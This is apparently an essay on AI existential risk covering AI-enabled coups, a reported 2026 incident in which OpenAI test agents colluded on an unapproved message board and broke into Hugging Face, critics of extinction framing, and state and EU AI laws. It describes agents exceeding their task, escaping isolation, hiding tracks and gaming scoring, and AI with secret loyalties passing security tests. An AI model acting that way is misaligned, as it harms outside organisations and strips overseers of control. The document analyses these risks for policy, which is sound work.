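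In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. People who want to seize power by force have always needed many soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. In August 1991, for example, hardliners failed to take control of the Soviet Union partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building.

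Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass security tests, enter military service and later act on that loyalty. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to AI that far outperforms people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

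If each helper has an independent 5% chance of refusing or exposing a plot, and one is enough to stop it, a plot with 100 helpers has about a 0.6% chance of surviving, while a plot with 5 has about a 77% chance. Copies of the same AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, rather than decide independently. The public's protection would depend heavily on how one developer had trained that model.

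This kind of coup doesn't require misalignment. A system that does exactly what its owner wants is ideal for a plotter, so research that only makes AI more obedient could increase the danger. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, check systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent groups.

Restricting the most dangerous AI abilities to very few people could help keep them from terrorists, but it could also make it easier for those few people to stage a coup. Giving access to several vetted organisations that watch one another might be a reasonable compromise, though each additional organisation is another place from which someone could steal the system.

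Franzen expects that if a powerful AI threatened humanity, people could fight back with comparably powerful AI systems on their side. That is reasonable if many groups have such systems, but much less so if one group keeps the best system to itself, which is the situation that worries Davidson and colleagues.

Their argument concerns future systems, and parts of the coup they describe may prove difficult. The plotters would need machines that could do the work of soldiers and police, or a way to keep enough human soldiers and police obedient, and their opponents could use AI to discover the plot. The new rulers might also lose power after a few years, in which case the coup would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe. Even if the dictatorship were permanent, many people wouldn't say that AI had destroyed us.

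### Three accounts of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face and took information from its database while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

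One account is that the agents were misaligned. OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do, but METR found that they seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The unapproved board and the number of agents involved also make it hard to dismiss the attack as one system's random error. This account suggests training agents to stay within their task and watching them closely enough to interrupt them when they don't.

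Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to describing the episode as one of rogue agents that escape from their cages, scheme and collude. The L.A. Times column quotes her as saying that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". She is right that words like "scheme" can suggest more humanlike intentions than anyone has shown. But we can say that the agents did something their developers didn't want without assuming that the agents resented being confined.

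Several facts support Mitchell's account that OpenAI was negligent. The company had deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the attack, and the agents' isolation failed. OpenAI's monitoring was also poor. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July.

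Testers often have to remove a system's usual restrictions to find out the worst it can do, so disabling the safeguards was not necessarily careless in itself. The more serious failure was to do this where the agents could reach another company's computers. The remedy is to isolate such tests properly and have outsiders check the arrangements beforehand, perhaps with a legal duty to pay for any damage.

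The third account is that competition is responsible. If every developer is in a hurry to test and release its next model, each will be tempted to spend less time on isolation and monitoring. Anthropic made the same sort of mistake as OpenAI. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests. It is reasonable to suspect that such similar failures at two rivals have a common cause.

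That cause might be haste, or it might be that both companies were doing something new and difficult. The Uber investigation uncovered a particular decision and the pressure behind it. Comparable evidence about OpenAI would be that a manager knew the isolation was weak and went ahead to keep up with a rival. OpenAI also had some freedom to slow down. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, although we can't infer from such a short pause whether it could sustain a long one. If competition is the main problem, the remedy is a common standard for dangerous tests, so that companies don't fall behind by being careful.

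All three accounts can be true at once. Suppose that agents try to go beyond their task in 20% of tests, and that isolation independently fails in 5%. A breach requires both, so it happens in 1% of tests. Suppose also that isolation would fail in only 1% of tests if companies weren't in a hurry. Either perfectly aligned agents or perfect isolation would prevent every breach, and removing the hurry would prevent 80% of them. These shares add up to 280%, so dividing 100% of the responsibility among the three causes makes little sense. Asking which cause we can reduce most easily and reliably is more useful.

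Better isolation was probably the answer for the agents of July 2026, and engineers already know a good deal about it. It may not remain the answer as systems become more capable, because it works only if developers correctly judge what a system can escape, and OpenAI misjudged that in July.

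## Asking whether extinction should be the main concern

Asking how, when or through whose fault AI might destroy us still treats extinction, or something close to it, as the outcome that matters most. Many critics reject that priority. In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that the real objection to its claims is to their framing more than their probabilities. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Most coverage had rested on the assumption that the people who build AI know best whether it will kill us.

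Critics like these usually make some mixture of three claims: that AI won't cause human extinction, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, and that this talk serves the industry. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a warning about extinction could be correct and still distract people from present harm.

Claims about extinction, distraction and self-interest need different evidence. Whether AI could cause extinction depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can stop them. Anyone who claims that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has to show that those harms would have received more money, legislation or attention if people had talked less about extinction. The claim that people warn of extinction out of self-interest needs evidence about who gains from the warnings and whether those people believe what they say.

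### Is the danger real?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes all three claims. He says that in the sixty years since Good's paper nobody has observed an AI system that keeps improving itself, and that the fear of extinction mainly distracts people from the growing economic and computing power of a few companies.

His evidence ends in November 2025. A year later, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this estimate relies on scores from well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. A doubling of speed is also far from Good's intelligence explosion, but it weakens an argument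 that depends on AI not speeding up AI development at all.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep us alive, since it would need people to mine its metals, build its chips and run its power stations. They say it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and that each major step towards one would give people a chance to intervene. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues doubt that these chances would help much once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into giving it what it needed.

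Richards and colleagues accept that extinction is possible, but think it too unlikely to be a global priority. They compare the case for worrying with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty matters however unlikely it is, and note that governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet over the next century at about one in a million. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at 5%, 50,000 times Ord's figure. So the asteroid comparison will convince only readers who already think the risk from AI is tiny.

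Other critics leave the question open. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic says it is reasonable to worry about a future superintelligence, but the debate is largely beside the point because flawed AI is already doing immense harm. He cites a CNN story about a US military analyst who used a chatbot in spring 2026 to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes took off to intercept the ship before officials realised the mistake.

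Marcetic takes this so seriously partly because a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten humanity. His best example of a present danger is therefore also an existential risk, although it doesn't require a superintelligence.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

The distraction claim is partly about psychology, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

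One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

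| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
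| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the many hypotheses the study tested. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability for existential harm by about a quarter of a point. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one of those ratings fell, by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce the fall.

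This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is more than the experiments can show. A participant can rate every danger a 9, but a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has less room there for stories about biased software. And because the control group read nothing, these results don't show what people would have thought if they had instead read about immediate harms for the same few minutes. Comparing the people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms would come closer to showing that.

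Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, although hardly anything could have more impact than the end of humanity. That suggests these ratings are a poor guide to how people would choose between the two.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle questions about institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can consider only so many dangers. A minister with time for only one more bill faces a trade-off between the two kinds of harm, even if every voter worries about both.

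Swoboda and colleagues examine whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions. As they reconstruct the argument, critics say this talk increases investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't yet exist. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

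They find the argument largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the money and the worry. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite Grunewald's 2023 finding that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while concern about extinction rose.

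But growth doesn't rule out distraction. Suppose a newspaper's articles on AI's present harms rise from 100 to 150 a year, while all its articles on AI rise from 200 to 600. Coverage of present harms has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 50% to 25%, and we can't tell how much it would have grown without the warnings. Comparing similar funders or parliamentary committees, some of which took up extinction and some of which didn't, would help. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training.

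### Who gains from the warnings?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction, sees the warnings as a diversion by the same people who invest in AI companies. She and the philosopher Émile Torres have also traced the warnings to what they call TESCREAL, a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe this work as a map of the debate's ideological origins. Such a history may explain why the idea of extinction by AI appealed to particular people, but it gives little evidence that they are wrong, and the same is true of a profit motive.

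Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco, have usually played down the danger. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be strange if the company wanted to advertise those risks. The bill that Newsom vetoed is also hard to explain as a favour to the industry. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety helped to draft it, and it would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable.

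El Louadi more specifically accuses the largest companies of presenting themselves as the only ones who can handle such a dangerous technology, and so escaping antitrust and privacy rules. We could check this against their lobbying. A company that supports licences that small rivals can't afford, but opposes liability for itself, would fit the accusation fairly well.

General suspicion about motives is less useful. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports a theory that AI companies call for a slowdown because they want to spend less on a race nobody can win. Earlier critics had said that warnings about AI help companies raise more capital. Each explanation may be true of different people, but suspicion can explain both raising more money and spending less, so it doesn't help much in predicting what companies will do.

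The L.A. Times column mentions a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that warns of "existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to keep investors from later suing them for hiding something, so the warning is neither just a sales pitch nor a considered forecast.

Ball and Bender make a stronger point when they ask who gets to count as an expert. METR could study Anthropic's research only with Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic decided what outsiders could read. Even if everyone involved is sincere, companies with a large stake in the answer control much of the best evidence, whether alarming or reassuring.

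### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to basing policy on probabilities of extinction, give an alternative account of where AI is going. Their *AI as Normal Technology* was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world but spread gradually through institutions that people could shape. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

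In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI's main effects will take decades because many bottlenecks separate what AI can do from what organisations can do with it. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, replies that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. Mounk is right that such a change would be abnormal, but Narayanan's theory is mainly about speed and control.

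If change is slow, people have time to notice problems and keep AI as a tool under their control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to drastic measures against a superintelligence. Narayanan still calls existential threats a valid concern and is glad that people study them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this. It argues that advanced AI will spread quickly, that control without alignment won't be enough, and that we should prepare for speculative dangers before they become immediate. Marcetic's story about the Chinese ship partly supports the point about speed. The analyst could start using a chatbot without anyone redesigning the command, and one careless report was enough to get planes into the air. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that one person using a chatbot is far from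 giving it control of a navy, but the case shows that serious harm can happen before whole institutions have reorganised.

The attack on Hugging Face raised a different problem. OpenAI's agents were still in testing, and slow adoption offers no protection from harm done before a system is adopted. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

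These are substantial concessions, but in their view the theory survives. They think known methods would have prevented the attack, and that the next dollar would do more good in AI control than in alignment. AI control means monitoring and restrictions that limit what a system can do even if it has the wrong goals. They don't consider control a solved problem for more capable agents, and they want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

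Their optimism rests partly on what they call continuity. "Rogue" agents became widely known while they were still far from doing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. That is somewhat reassuring, but any agents that covered their tracks well would have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's agents had also communicated through an old wiki before the attack. According to the forum post *AI 185 preference cascade*, OpenAI decided not to disclose this, which would have kept outsiders from using it as an early warning.

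Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reads the same attack very differently. He argues that it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He says that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes produces models that cheat more cleverly. He puts the chance of a takeover at about one in two if people were to build AI as fast and as easily as they could.

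Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Christiano about whether people can keep catching agents that misbehave, though they don't deny that agents do. Researchers could get some evidence by planting known misbehaviour in tests and measuring how much of it monitors catch as models improve. If the share caught stayed high over several generations of models, we should be more confident in control.

The forum post *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Like the charge of self-interest made against the other side, this tells us little about who is right.

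### AI safety and AI doom

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguishes between "AI safety and AI doom". You can want companies to test their systems carefully without believing that a superintelligence will exterminate humanity.

Pinker criticizes a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project that the blogger Scott Alexander coauthored. In it, an AI appears friendly and cures most diseases. When people get in its way, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander estimates a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

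Pinker remarks that 2027, the forecast's most likely year when it was published, is only about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecast's lead author, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, which is a prediction about AI progress, not everyone's death.

In 2019 Pinker said the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer had a straightforward solution, which was not to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with the solution, but they fear that somebody will build it anyway. So part of the dispute is about how companies and governments behave, and knowing more about machine intelligence won't settle that part.

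Pinker's distinction works well for beliefs but less well for practical work. Isolating agents properly during a test prevents a break-in today and might hinder a takeover later, so engineers needn't decide which of the two they are trying to prevent. The distinction also conflicts with the way many people now use the words. According to Mother Jones, a small circle of non-profits that mainly fear existential risk has almost monopolised the term "AI safety".

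### Agreeing for different reasons

Some writers try to join the two sides by pointing to shared causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential risks worse, as the false report about the Chinese ship might have done. The idea is close to accumulative risk. The paper describes possible mechanisms but doesn't estimate their strength. It gives a reason to study the connections, but it doesn't show that work on any particular present harm would noticeably reduce the risk of extinction.

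*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the links between them. The University of Zurich likewise quotes Gilardi as saying that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or". Richards and colleagues don't want the risk of extinction to be a global priority, but they think everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They also expect defences against AI-assisted scams to help against manipulation by a superintelligence.

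People can also support the same policy without agreeing on the facts. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that companies will care less about the damage they do if they believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race. He and Christiano could both support rules that slow the race, even though Newport considers superintelligence a fantasy and Christiano fears it may arrive soon.

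Campaigners may have a tactical reason to cooperate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't kept the public mobilised, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. They find that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote ten months before Coxon's thread, so their claim about extinction warnings may be out of date. If they are right about which messages raise concern, someone who fears extinction might win more allies by talking about work. But those allies may be satisfied with a retraining scheme and take no interest in dangerous experiments.

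### Where people still have to choose

A bill to ban superintelligence, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, shows how far such an alliance can go. People who fear superintelligence have an obvious reason to support the ban, and sceptics who think superintelligence is impossible might accept the ban as harmless. But if the sceptics are right, the ban would do nothing for workers who lose their jobs to existing AI, and a sceptic could reasonably want Congress to spend the time on those workers instead.

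Sometimes a measure that helps with one danger makes another worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models. Such limits make sense if the aim is to stop an uncontrollable system from spreading, but they can also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. A legislator who agrees that both problems matter still needs a way to decide whether to allow a release.

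Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict over what to fix. Removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about an AI takeover.

Budgets cause the same difficulty even when the measures don't conflict. Suppose an agency has $100 million, and both sides would spend $40 million on investigating incidents and protecting computer networks. The other $60 million could pay for inspections of hiring and policing software, or for research on controlling more capable agents. To divide it, the agency has to judge how likely extinction is and how much each kind of work would achieve.

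The agency doesn't need to decide which danger is the main concern, though, because the next dollar isn't always best spent on the larger danger. A city with plenty of cardiologists but no fire brigade can regard heart disease as a bigger threat than house fires and still spend its next million on a fire engine.

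## What each framing makes urgent in law and policy

An agency can fund both inspections and research, but a law has to specify who must do what. Each way of stating AI risk suggests placing legal duties on different people. The table gives a plausible first measure for each framing.

| Framing | Who must act | First measure | What it tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Developers of the most capable models, and governments able to stop them | Limits on building or testing systems that could escape control | Losses of influence that involve no escape |
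| Misuse | Developers, and suppliers of dangerous materials | Restrict access to the most dangerous abilities | Abuse by the people who keep access |
| Structural competition | Rival governments and companies, acting together | One enforceable rule for every competitor | A single reckless or malicious group |
| Gradual decline | Legislatures, courts and public services | Keep people able to run essential services without AI | Disasters that happen within a few years |
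| Concentrated power | Legislatures, courts and company boards | Outside checks on whoever controls the best models | Theft and misuse as more people gain access |
| Present harms | Regulators, employers and courts | Enforce existing rights and compensate victims | Dangers that have no victims yet |
| Normal technology | Organisations that adopt AI, and their regulators | Make developers liable and help society recover from failures | Harm that spreads before institutions adapt |

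Few real policies belong in only one row. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores AI policies on five goals: safety, national security, civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy. One bill can score highly on several. The scores measure how much a text emphasises a goal, so a high safety score doesn't show that a bill would make anyone safer.

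### Measures that get in each other's way

Keeping a powerful model from terrorists and preventing a coup call for opposite policies on access. Suppose each organisation that stores a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has an independent 2% chance each year of having it stolen. If ten organisations store copies, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18%. But if only one organisation has a copy, nobody else can match what it does with the model.

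Governments could avoid part of this conflict by dividing authority over a model without making more copies of it. One company would keep the weights, but two outside bodies would have to approve any military use of the model. Thieves would have no extra targets. The arrangement would fail if the company could bypass the approvals, so someone would have to check that it couldn't.

Slowing a race causes a different conflict, this time with competition law. If competition is the problem, the obvious remedy is for rivals to slow down together. But an agreement among the largest companies to hold back their products looks like a cartel to a competition authority, and US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. A government could grant an exemption or set the limit itself. A government limit seems better to anyone worried about concentrated power, because the largest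 companies then wouldn't decide how fast their smaller rivals may go.

People also disagree about when to act. Carvão and colleagues recall the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what it will do, but by the time its effects are clear, it is too entrenched to change easily. People who expect a takeover or a gradual loss of influence worry more about acting too late, while people who see AI as a normal technology worry more about writing a mistaken guess into law that is then hard to change.

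### How the laws define the danger

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first of three similar state laws. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 ...", or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

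The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

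Each part of "Will AI destroy us?" becomes narrower here. "AI" becomes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, "us" becomes more than 50 people, "destroy" becomes death, serious injury or loss of property, and "will" becomes a foreseeable and material risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

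Howard's clairvoyant could count the deaths and total the damage, but she would still have to ask what makes oversight "meaningful" or a contribution "material". Although the definition is far more precise than the everyday question, courts will have to decide what some of its terms mean.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people and would have required audits starting in 2030. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 and does not require audits. The lower threshold would matter for an accident that killed 70 people, but not for extinction, which would far exceed both.

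New York began with a stricter law. According to the summary in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the version enacted in December 2025 prohibited developers from deploying models that posed a risk of "critical harm". On 27 March 2026, the governor signed changes negotiated with lawmakers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act replaces that term with California's "catastrophic risk". The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, mainly requires disclosure and reporting from developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

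Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as using the "same core regulatory template". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act uses the broader term "systemic risk" for risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The term includes harm to public health, safety, "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", with no minimum number of deaths. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to meet the act's binding requirements. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful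 manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example.

A broad definition is harder to apply. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, objects that terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" are unclear and partly redundant. A company can't easily tell whether a slow fall in trust in elections counts as a systemic risk of its own model. The answer is clearer under California's definition, which usually doesn't cover such a fall.

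### What the companies must do

In California, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for identifying and addressing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These assessments matter for the takeover framing because a system could escape before its developer releases it.

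Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. An executive could therefore break the law by publicly calling a model harmless after reading an internal report to the contrary, but not by sincerely giving a P(doom) of 2% or 40% on reasonable grounds.

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states the limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public records laws, which keeps details of security flaws from attackers but also from voters. The states will publish only anonymized annual summaries.

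The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the reporting duty can be. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the categories that require death or injury don't apply, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, and its agents used a message board the company hadn't approved, but it's debatable whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI. If it doesn't, OpenAI might not have had to report the most widely discussed warning sign of 2026.

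The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.01% and 0.03% of revenue. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine does.

Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which California dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two laws. Under the bill, audits start in 2028, the company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and with its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The law firm Akerman compares this approach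 to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves other people to judge those risks.

The EU code comes closer to requiring a judgement of the risk itself, since companies that sign it commit to keeping systemic risks "acceptable". But the company first judges what is acceptable, so the code's effect depends largely on how willing regulators are to overrule the company.

### What falls outside the definitions

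The state laws suit the takeover and misuse framings best, but they cover even these only partly. A superintelligence that escaped and released a pathogen would meet the definition. But if criminals closely supervised a model while it attacked a hospital network, the law's category for unsupervised cyberattacks wouldn't apply, even if 60 patients died.

Gradual disempowerment is almost entirely absent from the law. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose their influence over the economy without any incident, death or property damage. Greenblatt's peaceful scenario, in which AI systems acquire nearly everything through their own labour, wouldn't be covered either. Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" might be covered only at the end, when a cyberattack on power grids triggers the collapse of a society that has been weakening for years.

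The laws' definition also mostly leaves out concentrated power. People could use obedient AI systems to carry out a coup without any model evading anyone's control. The laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity, so a lawful AI-assisted military strike falls outside the definition, however many people it kills. These are state laws, and states have limited power over the federal government, but the exclusion leaves out one of the actors most able to misuse AI.

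Structural risk fits these laws poorly because each developer assesses its own models. If trading systems from five companies crashed the market together, each might reasonably say that its own model wasn't at fault. New York's law also excludes losses in the value of shares, so the trillion dollars briefly lost in the 2010 flash crash wouldn't count as damage, even if frontier models had caused the crash.

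Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic risks the law addresses with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Other laws can still cover those harms, and New York's act expressly leaves other legal duties in place. A narrow definition of catastrophic risk is a problem only if legislators treat it as a complete list of the harms AI can cause.

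SB 53 goes further than its definition suggests by establishing a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing service meant to widen access to AI research. This is a modest response to concentrated power. It would spread access to computing without giving anyone a copy of a company's most dangerous model.

### Proposals that answer different questions

Several recent proposals go beyond disclosure, and they are easier to compare once we know which question each one answers.

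The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement mentions dangers from economic obsolescence to extinction, so people with quite different fears can sign it. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 would put a ban into law.

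The conditions for lifting the ban are vague. If "broad consensus" means that 90% of AI researchers think superintelligence is safe, the ban could last for decades, because AI Impacts keeps finding wide disagreement in the field. If it means a simple majority, the ban could end while 49% of researchers still expect a disaster.

Others ask how fast AI should advance, as in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reports that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate.

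Each of Amodei's steps needs more parties to agree than the one before. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. The second step needs rival companies to agree and probably needs an exception from competition law. The third needs agreement between governments that distrust one another. The first step is therefore the easiest, but it also does the least to slow anyone down, although evaluators might discover something that persuades companies to stop.

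The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, deals with how companies govern themselves. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) describes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could make it harder for an executive to ignore a warning, but they don't limit what the companies may build or how quickly. Because the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, a company can disregard its auditor's findings, which would be riskier under Illinois' law.

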